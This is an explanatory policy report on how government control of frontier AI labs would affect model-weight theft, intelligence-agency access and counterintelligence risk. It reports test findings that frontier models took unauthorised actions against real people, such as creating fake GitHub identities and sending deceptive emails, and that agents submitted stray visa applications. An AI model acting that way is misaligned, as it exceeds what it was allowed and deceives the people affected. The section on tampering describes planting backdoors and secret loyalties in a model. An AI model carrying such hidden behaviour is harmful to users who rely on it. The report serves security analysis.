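# How State Control of Frontier AI Would Change Security and Counterintelligence Risks

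## What state control means and what there is to protect

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and governments are increasingly interested in them. A model that helps a programmer find and repair software flaws can also help an intruder find and exploit them. Intelligence services and armed forces want such models for their own work and want to keep them from their rivals.

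Some people conclude that the state should control or own the companies that build frontier AI. State control means a government's power to decide who builds, uses or sees a frontier AI system. A government can acquire that power by agreement, contract, order or ownership. No country has yet tried full state control, so the evidence about its effects on security comes from recent dealings between governments and AI companies, the history of older state secrets, and theoretical argument.

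### Degrees of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay by a single analyst, treats outright seizure as the far end of a long range of measures. Public debate tends to use the word "nationalisation", which suggests this extreme, where a government takes a company from its shareholders. On the essay's view, the practical questions are who holds a model, who may release it, who may use it, and who has the final say when these parties disagree. A government can settle all of these in its own favour without owning any shares. The measures can be arranged as a ladder, with the state gaining more power over the developer at each rung.

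The lowest level of state control is voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models. A department web page announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, but the page soon disappeared. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary route for early government access to some models. These arrangements may be less voluntary in practice than they appear, since the same essay mentions reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation before a major launch. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the outcome.

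Procurement contracts give the state more leverage, because a large customer can press for its own terms. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but did not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits. Both sides accepted that the military should have the models, but they disagreed over whether a seller may forbid a lawful use.

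A binding order leaves the company no choice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A less clear case followed in 2026, when the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Officials said they believed they knew of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or details, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The restriction had the effect of an order, but there was no settled procedure behind it, and nobody could say clearly which official or agency had the authority to decide.

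Mandated security would require developers to protect their models to a standard the government sets. Most examples are proposals. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest level on a scale explained below. That effort would build the defences, but legally requiring developers to adopt them would be a further step. Officials are reportedly also considering whether to require labs to tell the government about security breaches.

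Part ownership has advocates, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of each large AI company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes the idea, cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. In other industries, the administration has already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share", which carries special rights, in U.S. Steel.

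The top rung is a national project, a single frontier AI programme under government direction, whether or not the government owns the companies in it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and compared it to the Manhattan Project. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review's analyst reads that wording as early contingency planning. He or she doubts that a sudden takeover is likely and expects state control to grow gradually, from reporting duties to conditions on release and then to classified development work. Seizure would become a serious option only if these measures fell short or a crisis intervened. The process could speed up if a model showed alarming new abilities,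 officials learned of a training run too late, the military came to rely heavily on a few models, or China made a breakthrough.

The ladder ranks measures by the state's power over a company, which is a poor guide to the risk from foreign spies. That risk depends on the attack surface, meaning all the people, machines and places through which an attacker could get in, and a modest agreement can enlarge it more than a change of ownership would. A voluntary test can put a model on a government network and its results in the files of several agencies. If the government instead takes a tenth of a company's shares, the Treasury may receive dividends without any official having access to the model.

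### The Chinese party-state and its AI companies

China shows how much control a state can have over AI companies while owning little of them. According to the Cairo Review's essay, the party-state (the Communist Party together with the government it directs) has so many other ways to control its leading AI companies that it rarely needs to take them over. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could do so overnight, which the essay calls partly true and mostly misleading. The party-state can subject a company to cybersecurity reviews and data rules, make it register its models, and steer state-owned firms into partnership with it. It also influences who gets computing power. The current Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models and national monitoring. The essay calls this whole arrangement "state steering".

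Beijing has its own reasons not to take over AI companies. They depend on a few excellent engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and a lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. Even in a crisis over Taiwan or after an American breakthrough, the analyst expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, a deeper party presence inside companies, compulsory government access and direct instructions, and to expropriate a company only if it was both indispensable and unmanageable.

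The essay also claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American service for electronic spying and code-breaking. Outsiders can see much less of China's military dealings than of America's, so a lack of evidence means less in China's case. Whether or not the comparison holds, Chinese analysts already cite the engineers at the NSA as proof that American labs serve the state. If Beijing's intelligence services share that view, they have reason to treat those labs as top-priority targets long before Washington owns any of them.

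### Some terms from security work

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, stopping and misleading foreign intelligence services. It overlaps with computer security but is broader, since a foreign service that cannot break into a server may befriend, pay or threaten someone who has a password. To mislead a foreign service, an agency that discovers a spy may leave him in place for a time and feed him false material.

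An insider is any person or AI system with authorised access that could be used to do harm, on purpose or not. The term covers an engineer who sells documents or loses a laptop. It also covers an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, if it has permission to read or change a company's code.

Governments manage human insiders mainly through two rules, security clearance and need-to-know. A security clearance is a formal decision to trust someone with classified information, made after officials have vetted the person's background. Need-to-know limits the damage if that judgement turns out to be wrong, because it lets cleared people see only the secrets their own work requires. For instance, a cleared specialist in training data would have no right to see the results of an intelligence agency's tests on the finished model.

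### What a spy would want

The best-known asset to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the standard study of how to guard them, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for RAND, an American research organisation. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" because they embody a developer's spending on data, research and computing. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news report, points out that a thief can also run the stolen copy without the safeguards that the company applies to its public service. Weights are computer files, and they can be stolen through a break-in, a compromised supplier or an employee with access. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, gives the number of distinct attack methods as 38 in its summary of the study, also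 titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model on them. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Securing the data centre does not prevent distillation, because the rival receives the answers as a customer. Developers can defend against it by monitoring how customers behave or restricting who can become a customer.

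Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that they are spread across source code, internal documents, messages, experimental systems and the heads of researchers, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on. The study identifies 44 methods of attack in nine categories and proposes five cumulative levels of defence, separate from the levels for weights. A foreign intelligence service might collect such secrets by hiring a researcher, by cultivating one at a conference, or by reading the company's internal chat. No large file has to move, so a system that looks for unusual data transfers would miss much of this collection.

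The prompts and logs of sensitive users, meaning the questions they put to a model and the records the service keeps of them, also need protection. Reports from June 2026, cited in the Cairo Review's essay, suggested that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If so, a log of that work could show Beijing which networks the Americans were examining and what they had found, and Chinese defenders could then fix the weaknesses or set traps. A spy might get such logs through the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model or the agency's own computers. This is an inference from how intelligence services operate. It matters for state control because the logs of spies and soldiers are a major target for a foreign power, while those of ordinary customers have limited value.

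Knowledge of a model's weaknesses is even more compact. The Fable 5 affair centred on a reported jailbreak, and a working jailbreak can be short enough to fit in an email. Test reports contain more of this knowledge, since they record which dangerous requests a model refuses, which it answers, and how the testers got past its defences. Each agency or outside evaluator that receives such a report gives thieves another place to steal it from. A thief can then attack the model through its public service, or deceive it when an opponent relies on it.

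The last item on the list is the ability to alter a model unnoticed. An attacker who can change the training data, training code or weights could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal. For example, a coding model might write secure software until a particular phrase appears in a request, then insert a vulnerability the attacker can use. A more ambitious attacker could train in a secret loyalty, which makes the model covertly serve a particular person or group against the interests of its stated users. Tampering requires write access, not just the read access that theft requires, so fewer insiders could help. But the attacker does not have to smuggle anything out afterwards, and the victim keeps using the model. The damage could be greatest in a government that relied on one model for many kinds of work.

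### How well the labs guard their models

RAND's study grades defences by the attacker they should be able to stop, on a scale from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals or small groups looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the leading state services |
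| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. A capable intelligence service has many targets and will not use its best methods on most of them. SL5 is for the target it wants above almost everything else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. As "plausibly" indicates, even the highest level carries no guarantee.

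On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a dispatch that Daily Sabah carried, said that it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions. A later article, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below level 3 rather than "at or just below" it.

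Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise rating, but the general picture is credible. Neither company disputes the rating in the replies that Newsit relays. Anthropic accepts that it must invest more against advanced state threats, and OpenAI says it has many layers of protection. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, similarly estimates that most frontier labs are somewhere between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker presents this as a personal guess, since companies do not publish their levels.

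If the report is right, the leading American labs can probably hold off criminals but are exposed to a determined state. But RAND designed the scale for model weights, so a lab at level 3 could be much weaker at guarding its research methods, which leak by other routes.

### The position in late 2026

American policy is still mostly on the lower rungs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The government appoints no common auditor, and the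 accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) are about how models behave, including a promise that they will not hack into systems in unintended ways, and none sets a standard for protecting weights from theft. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

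Opinion on state ownership does not divide neatly between left and right. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 16 September that he hoped the government would not take stakes in AI companies. BOL News quotes him as saying "We don't want government to get in the middle", though he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. In his R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer objects to both full ownership and partial stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that taxes or generally applicable rules can deal with the real concerns. At the other extreme, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the companies under the Defense Production Act and pay their owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and its control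 as a question of sovereignty. These arguments are mainly about markets and power, and they do not settle whether a state-owned lab would keep its secrets better.

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is the body most likely to shape the next step. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael among the other members, along with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report, which puts the deadline in early February 2027 at the earliest, counting from the announcement.

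According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The force's reported charter also raises the question of whether labs should be legally required to disclose breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would replace voluntary promises in the United States with binding rules on at least one point of security. Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can do much without legislation. The choice of Jay Clayton to lead the force may matter as much as its charter. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger part in evaluating advanced models. Clayton oversees those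 agencies and now leads the group that will advise the president on the government's role.

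## What access intelligence agencies could gain

American intelligence agencies already use frontier models and want more of them. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, told an audience in Maryland that "we want access to all the models". He named no developers and did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, run a version inside a government system, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. The type of access determines what an agency can do with a model and how many new opportunities thieves have to steal it.

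### Forms of access

In the simplest form of access, an agency queries a model before its release by sending questions to the developer's computers, much as a customer would. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, an agency with a month's head start can repair its own systems, or examine an opponent's, before most others have the same help. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) takes its title from a remark by Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, about models useful for hacking and cyberdefence. However, the developer may be able to see the agency's questions, which can themselves be secret.

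An intelligence agency can do more with a version of a model whose safeguards the developer has reduced. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a customer who asks for a working attack on a particular system should get little help. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give versions with reduced safeguards to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which has completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI's testers want to know what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model, but an intelligence agency could use the same version to mount attacks. CAISI's newer agreements also allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, which brings civilian testing closer to the agencies' work.

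Many commercial customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. An intelligence agency could do this with intercepted messages, reports from spies or records of foreign networks. The resulting model might recognise a military unit's jargon or the habits of a hacking group. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence services, permits agencies to use customised models where a commercial product would not suit the mission or its security. It also orders them to set up shared exchanges of data and models that users on several separate systems can reach. A fine-tuned model would itself need protection, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Someone who steals the tuned weights, or is able to question the model, might recover pieces of the classified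 material, and a shared exchange gives more people the opportunity to try.

If the model runs on an agency's own classified network, analysts can include secret documents in their questions, and the developer does not have to see either. The NSA collects a huge volume of data that an ordinary company buying the same model would not have, including intercepted foreign communications. David Imbordino, who leads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, wants AI to help analysts sort through this data and expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

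The Pentagon has also reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, Reuters reports. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Impact Level 6 is for information classified as secret, and Level 7 generally refers to systems for more sensitive material.

Even a classified network may depend on a private supplier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the agencies ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks. They were also short of the most advanced chips, partly because they had not budgeted enough in earlier years for facilities to house them. NSPM-11 calls for a plan to build high-security AI computing centres. Until these centres exist, the chip shortage will limit what an agency can run, whatever legal powers it has.

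A developer can let its model run on a government network while keeping control of the weights, for example by supplying them encrypted and approving each update. An agency that holds the weights outright can also copy them, train the refusals out of the model, search it for weaknesses without anyone watching, and keep using it after the developer objects. Agencies can already do all of this with open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, but no ordinary customer of a closed model can.

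An agency could also look inside the developer's own operations. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An official who could test these would see a dangerous ability emerge well before launch, and might also learn algorithmic secrets. User logs would show what everyone asks the model, whereas a customer normally sees only its own records. If a foreign ministry used an American chatbot to draft its negotiating positions, anyone with access to the logs could read the drafts. Officials could also misuse this kind of access to spy on their own citizens in new ways.

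So far the government has learned what happens inside the labs mostly from what companies choose to tell it, or when something goes wrong. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reports. Officials would learn about failures in a company's internal tests from such reports, but they would learn far more from a continuous view of training.

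Finally, a government may decide who else gets a model, even without running the model or seeing its weights. This power has already had large effects.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The main American instrument for early access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

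The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as covered. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials can choose together. Since these partners receive the model before the public does, the agencies could have it for considerably longer than a month before its public release.

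The NSA director's role in this is unusual. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There is a practical case for this, since few civilian offices know as much about breaking into computers. But the NSA also wants the models for its own work, so it would benefit from a threshold low enough to cover many of them.

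An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns. Sacks later called the shorter period a "game changer", saying labs could now take part without delaying their releases. The change cut the agencies' lead time by up to 60 days.

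Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence or approval before release. But Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA would apply the label using a secret test, and officials have to share the results with developers only "as appropriate". The order sets no penalty for refusing access after the label is applied, but a company that hopes to sell to the government, or fears an export restriction, may find it hard to refuse.

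The order also deals with leaks, but only in general terms. It subjects government access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The insider-risk requirement matters because the government's own staff could steal or misuse a model. But the order does not set a security level on RAND's scale, limit the number of people with access or require an outside audit. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

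### The framework since August

A White House official told The Next Web that the framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers had met its deadline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House went through the framework with the large developers on 4 August but does not plan to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies will know the details, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people.

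According to the people Nolan cites, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but nobody has clearly defined either condition. It leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Companies are to submit versions as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints, so an intelligence agency would see a nearly finished product and learn little about how the developer made it.

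The reported security rules are stricter than the wording of the order. Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. These logs help investigators trace a leak and may deter insiders, but they cannot stop someone from remembering a jailbreak. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan reads this as referring to the company's own employees. If she is right, a voluntary review would give the government some influence over how a lab uses its own unreleased model for up to a month.

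A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, is to run the reviews. This could keep the NSA from dominating them, but it also spreads knowledge of a model's weaknesses across more offices. The public, meanwhile, may learn less about those weaknesses. In a letter of 26 June, US Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

The choice of trusted partners is no clearer. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) said in October that the government had still not published criteria for it. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.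 It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for funding.

Some politicians would prefer to move the whole process to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". Himes would keep early access for the spy agencies but also wants the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy.

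It is unclear how many models have gone through the framework. Kosiba's August remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating or that any company had supplied a model through it. The best-documented cases of agencies using advanced models come from separate arrangements with Anthropic.

### The NSA, CISA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. Within weeks, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model.

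The NSA's work with Mythos has been partly defensive. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency uses versions of the model experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluates how well the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Whether an agency repairs such flaws or keeps them secret for its own use is a separate problem.

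Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood. The official said Mythos's work was part of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The model may well have performed impressively in that exercise, but Warner's claim does not show that it could have broken into those networks from outside.

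In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5. Defense One reports that the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions under previous agreements. By one account, its red teams also lost Mythos, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. The government later lifted the restrictions. The White House had interrupted a spy agency's work, which suggests that state control of a model does not guarantee every part of the state steady access to it.

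CISA had to wait longer for Mythos Preview, although it helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure and might seem an obvious early user of a model that finds software flaws. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations testing the model. Anthropic had briefed it on the model's abilities. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reports that CISA obtained full access only around 10 June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The NSA, which both attacks and defends networks, therefore had the model at least seven weeks before CISA got full access. The reason for the delay is uncertain, but the administration's cuts to CISA's capacity over the previous year may have played a part.

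The government can even get new models later than the public does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became publicly available in July but reached federal customers only in August, through a service that had passed the government's security approval. NSPM-11 orders the agencies to revise their purchasing rules to close this gap and make the most advanced models available "without delay". Careful vetting makes that harder, because staff must use an older model while a new one is being checked.

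### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and it was using Mythos while the department officially designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation followed a contract dispute earlier in the year, in which the department demanded Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Anthropic was also not among the seven companies that made agreements with the department for classified networks.

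The NSA nevertheless obtained exceptions and kept working with the company. This is evidence of how much the agencies value the most capable model, even when official policy is against its supplier. The government also made some concessions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May on a new contract that omitted the demand for "any lawful use". Officials said the contract would include an exception to prevent the model's use on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies.

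NSPM-11, issued the following month, was stricter. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American personnel depend. No company may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum repeats the rule for any entity, "commercial or otherwise". As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

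These terms would give an agency some of the benefits of holding the weights while the developer still owned them. They would also prevent an intruder in the developer's systems from sending a poisoned update straight to the military, provided that officials inspected updates properly. But a developer that discovered a serious flaw might have to wait for approval before fixing it. If the developer could no longer switch off its model, it also could not stop an official from misusing it, or readily shut down a copy that was itself behaving dangerously inside a classified network.

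### Keeping others out

The export controls of June 2026 are the clearest example of a state's power to deny a model to others. The administration cited national security, and Anthropic had to pull back Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reportedly barred foreign nationals from accessing the two models. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such a rule may apply to a company's own foreign engineers as well as its customers abroad.

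Such an order can keep a dangerous tool from a spy who poses as a customer, but it also shuts out allied defenders and legitimate businesses. By then Project Glasswing had expanded to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. Each was a possible route for a thief, but each was also using early access to find flaws in its own systems. The effects were also hard to confine to foreigners, as the loss of access inside the NSA shows.

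American officials have also reportedly asked for models to be withheld from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems, even though Britain is a close ally. In April the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. In July the institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Withholding models from the institute would remove one place from which the models' secrets could leak, but Washington would also lose a capable tester that had found behaviour American agencies needed to know about.

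The trusted-partner programme gives the government a milder form of the same power. A legal analysis published on Mondaq notes that the June order gives the government a role in deciding who gets a covered model early, as well as whether a model needs special treatment. A bank chosen for early access could fix its software before criminals had the same model, while a competitor that wasn't chosen would have to wait. The order does direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But each new partner also needs defences good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from exploiting its access, and a rural hospital is unlikely to have them.

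### What full control would add

Today's arrangements are the only basis for inferring what intelligence agencies would gain from full state control. The gain might be modest for much of their daily work, because American agencies can already buy leading models, run some of them on classified networks and ask to see others before release. State ownership would not by itself give them more chips or more analysts who know how to use the results.

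Intelligence agencies would probably gain the most from access earlier in a model's development. Under the present framework, officials see a model when it is almost ready to launch. In a state-controlled lab, they could test every checkpoint and influence what the model learns. For example, an agency might ask for a model trained on one country's industrial equipment, or one never trained to refuse certain requests. A commercial developer has little reason to build such models unless a customer pays for them, and may decline even then.

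Full control would also remove the company's right to refuse. The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to accept its terms by negotiation, and the dispute ended up in court. If the state owned the weights, officials would argue over surveillance or weapons among themselves, perhaps in secret. Kosiba has said that people at the NSA will always "double-, triple-check" that its use of models complies with the law, but that check is internal to the agency. A private supplier with its own limits adds an outside check, though an imperfect one, and state ownership would end it.

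The value of user logs to the agencies is harder to predict. Constitutional and statutory limits on surveillance would still apply to a government-owned lab, and NSPM-11 forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. But today a company can demand a proper legal request for its customers' records or challenge one in court. If the state owned the lab, the government would already hold the records. Foreigners have weaker protection under American surveillance law, and many would presumably assume that the NSA could read whatever they typed. Some would move to other models, so the logs might be less useful to the agencies, though easier to obtain.

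A government in full control could also keep a model to itself indefinitely. The June order allows a head start of up to 30 days and rules out compulsory licensing, but a state lab would not need licensing rules to withhold its own model. The government's intelligence agencies might then have a powerful hacking tool for years before hospitals or banks had anything comparable for their defence. That advantage would last only until a rival lab, at home or abroad, built a similar model. OpenAI and other developers have introduced models with similar abilities since Mythos appeared.

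How much of this the intelligence agencies would get depends on who ran the lab. If the NSA or the Pentagon ran it, they could get all of it. A civilian department could instead hold the weights, admit intelligence officers only for particular tasks, and give them no access to the logs. The NSA could then have less access to some models than it has now, even if the state fully owned the lab.

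## Software flaws and code-breaking methods held in secret

An intelligence agency with early or exclusive use of a frontier model could quickly build up a store of discoveries made with the model's help. These would mostly be zero-day flaws, which are software weaknesses that the maker does not know about and for which no repair exists. The agency's programmers, or the model, can turn a flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to break in, and combine it with software that hides on the victim's machine and sends back data. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos 5 to look for such weaknesses, according to New York Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which relays a New York Times report.

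Ways to break encryption are rarer than software flaws, and a single one can expose the traffic of many systems. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find new weaknesses in two cryptographic methods, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. NIST was considering one method as a future standard, and the other was a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. An attack on a simplified cipher helps cryptographers judge the full cipher's remaining safety margin, but does not break the full cipher.

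An agency can also plant a weakness. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a backdoor into it. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls. In 2015 the company discovered unauthorised changes in its code, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced one of the generator's constants. This probably let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic, using the kind of weakness the NSA had apparently designed for its own use.

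### The choice to disclose or keep

For each flaw, the agency must choose whether to tell the software's maker. If it does, the maker can repair the flaw for everyone, including the agency's targets. If it keeps quiet, it can go on spying through the flaw, but hospitals and banks that run the same software stay exposed. The NSA has long called weaknesses it thought safe to keep "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

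The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The other agencies have about a week to object. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a board that includes the CIA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department, along with civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

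Under the charter, the board should consider, among other things, how widely the product is used, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, whether users would install a fix, and how much intelligence the flaw could yield. The board can also choose a step short of full disclosure, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw the government has kept secret.

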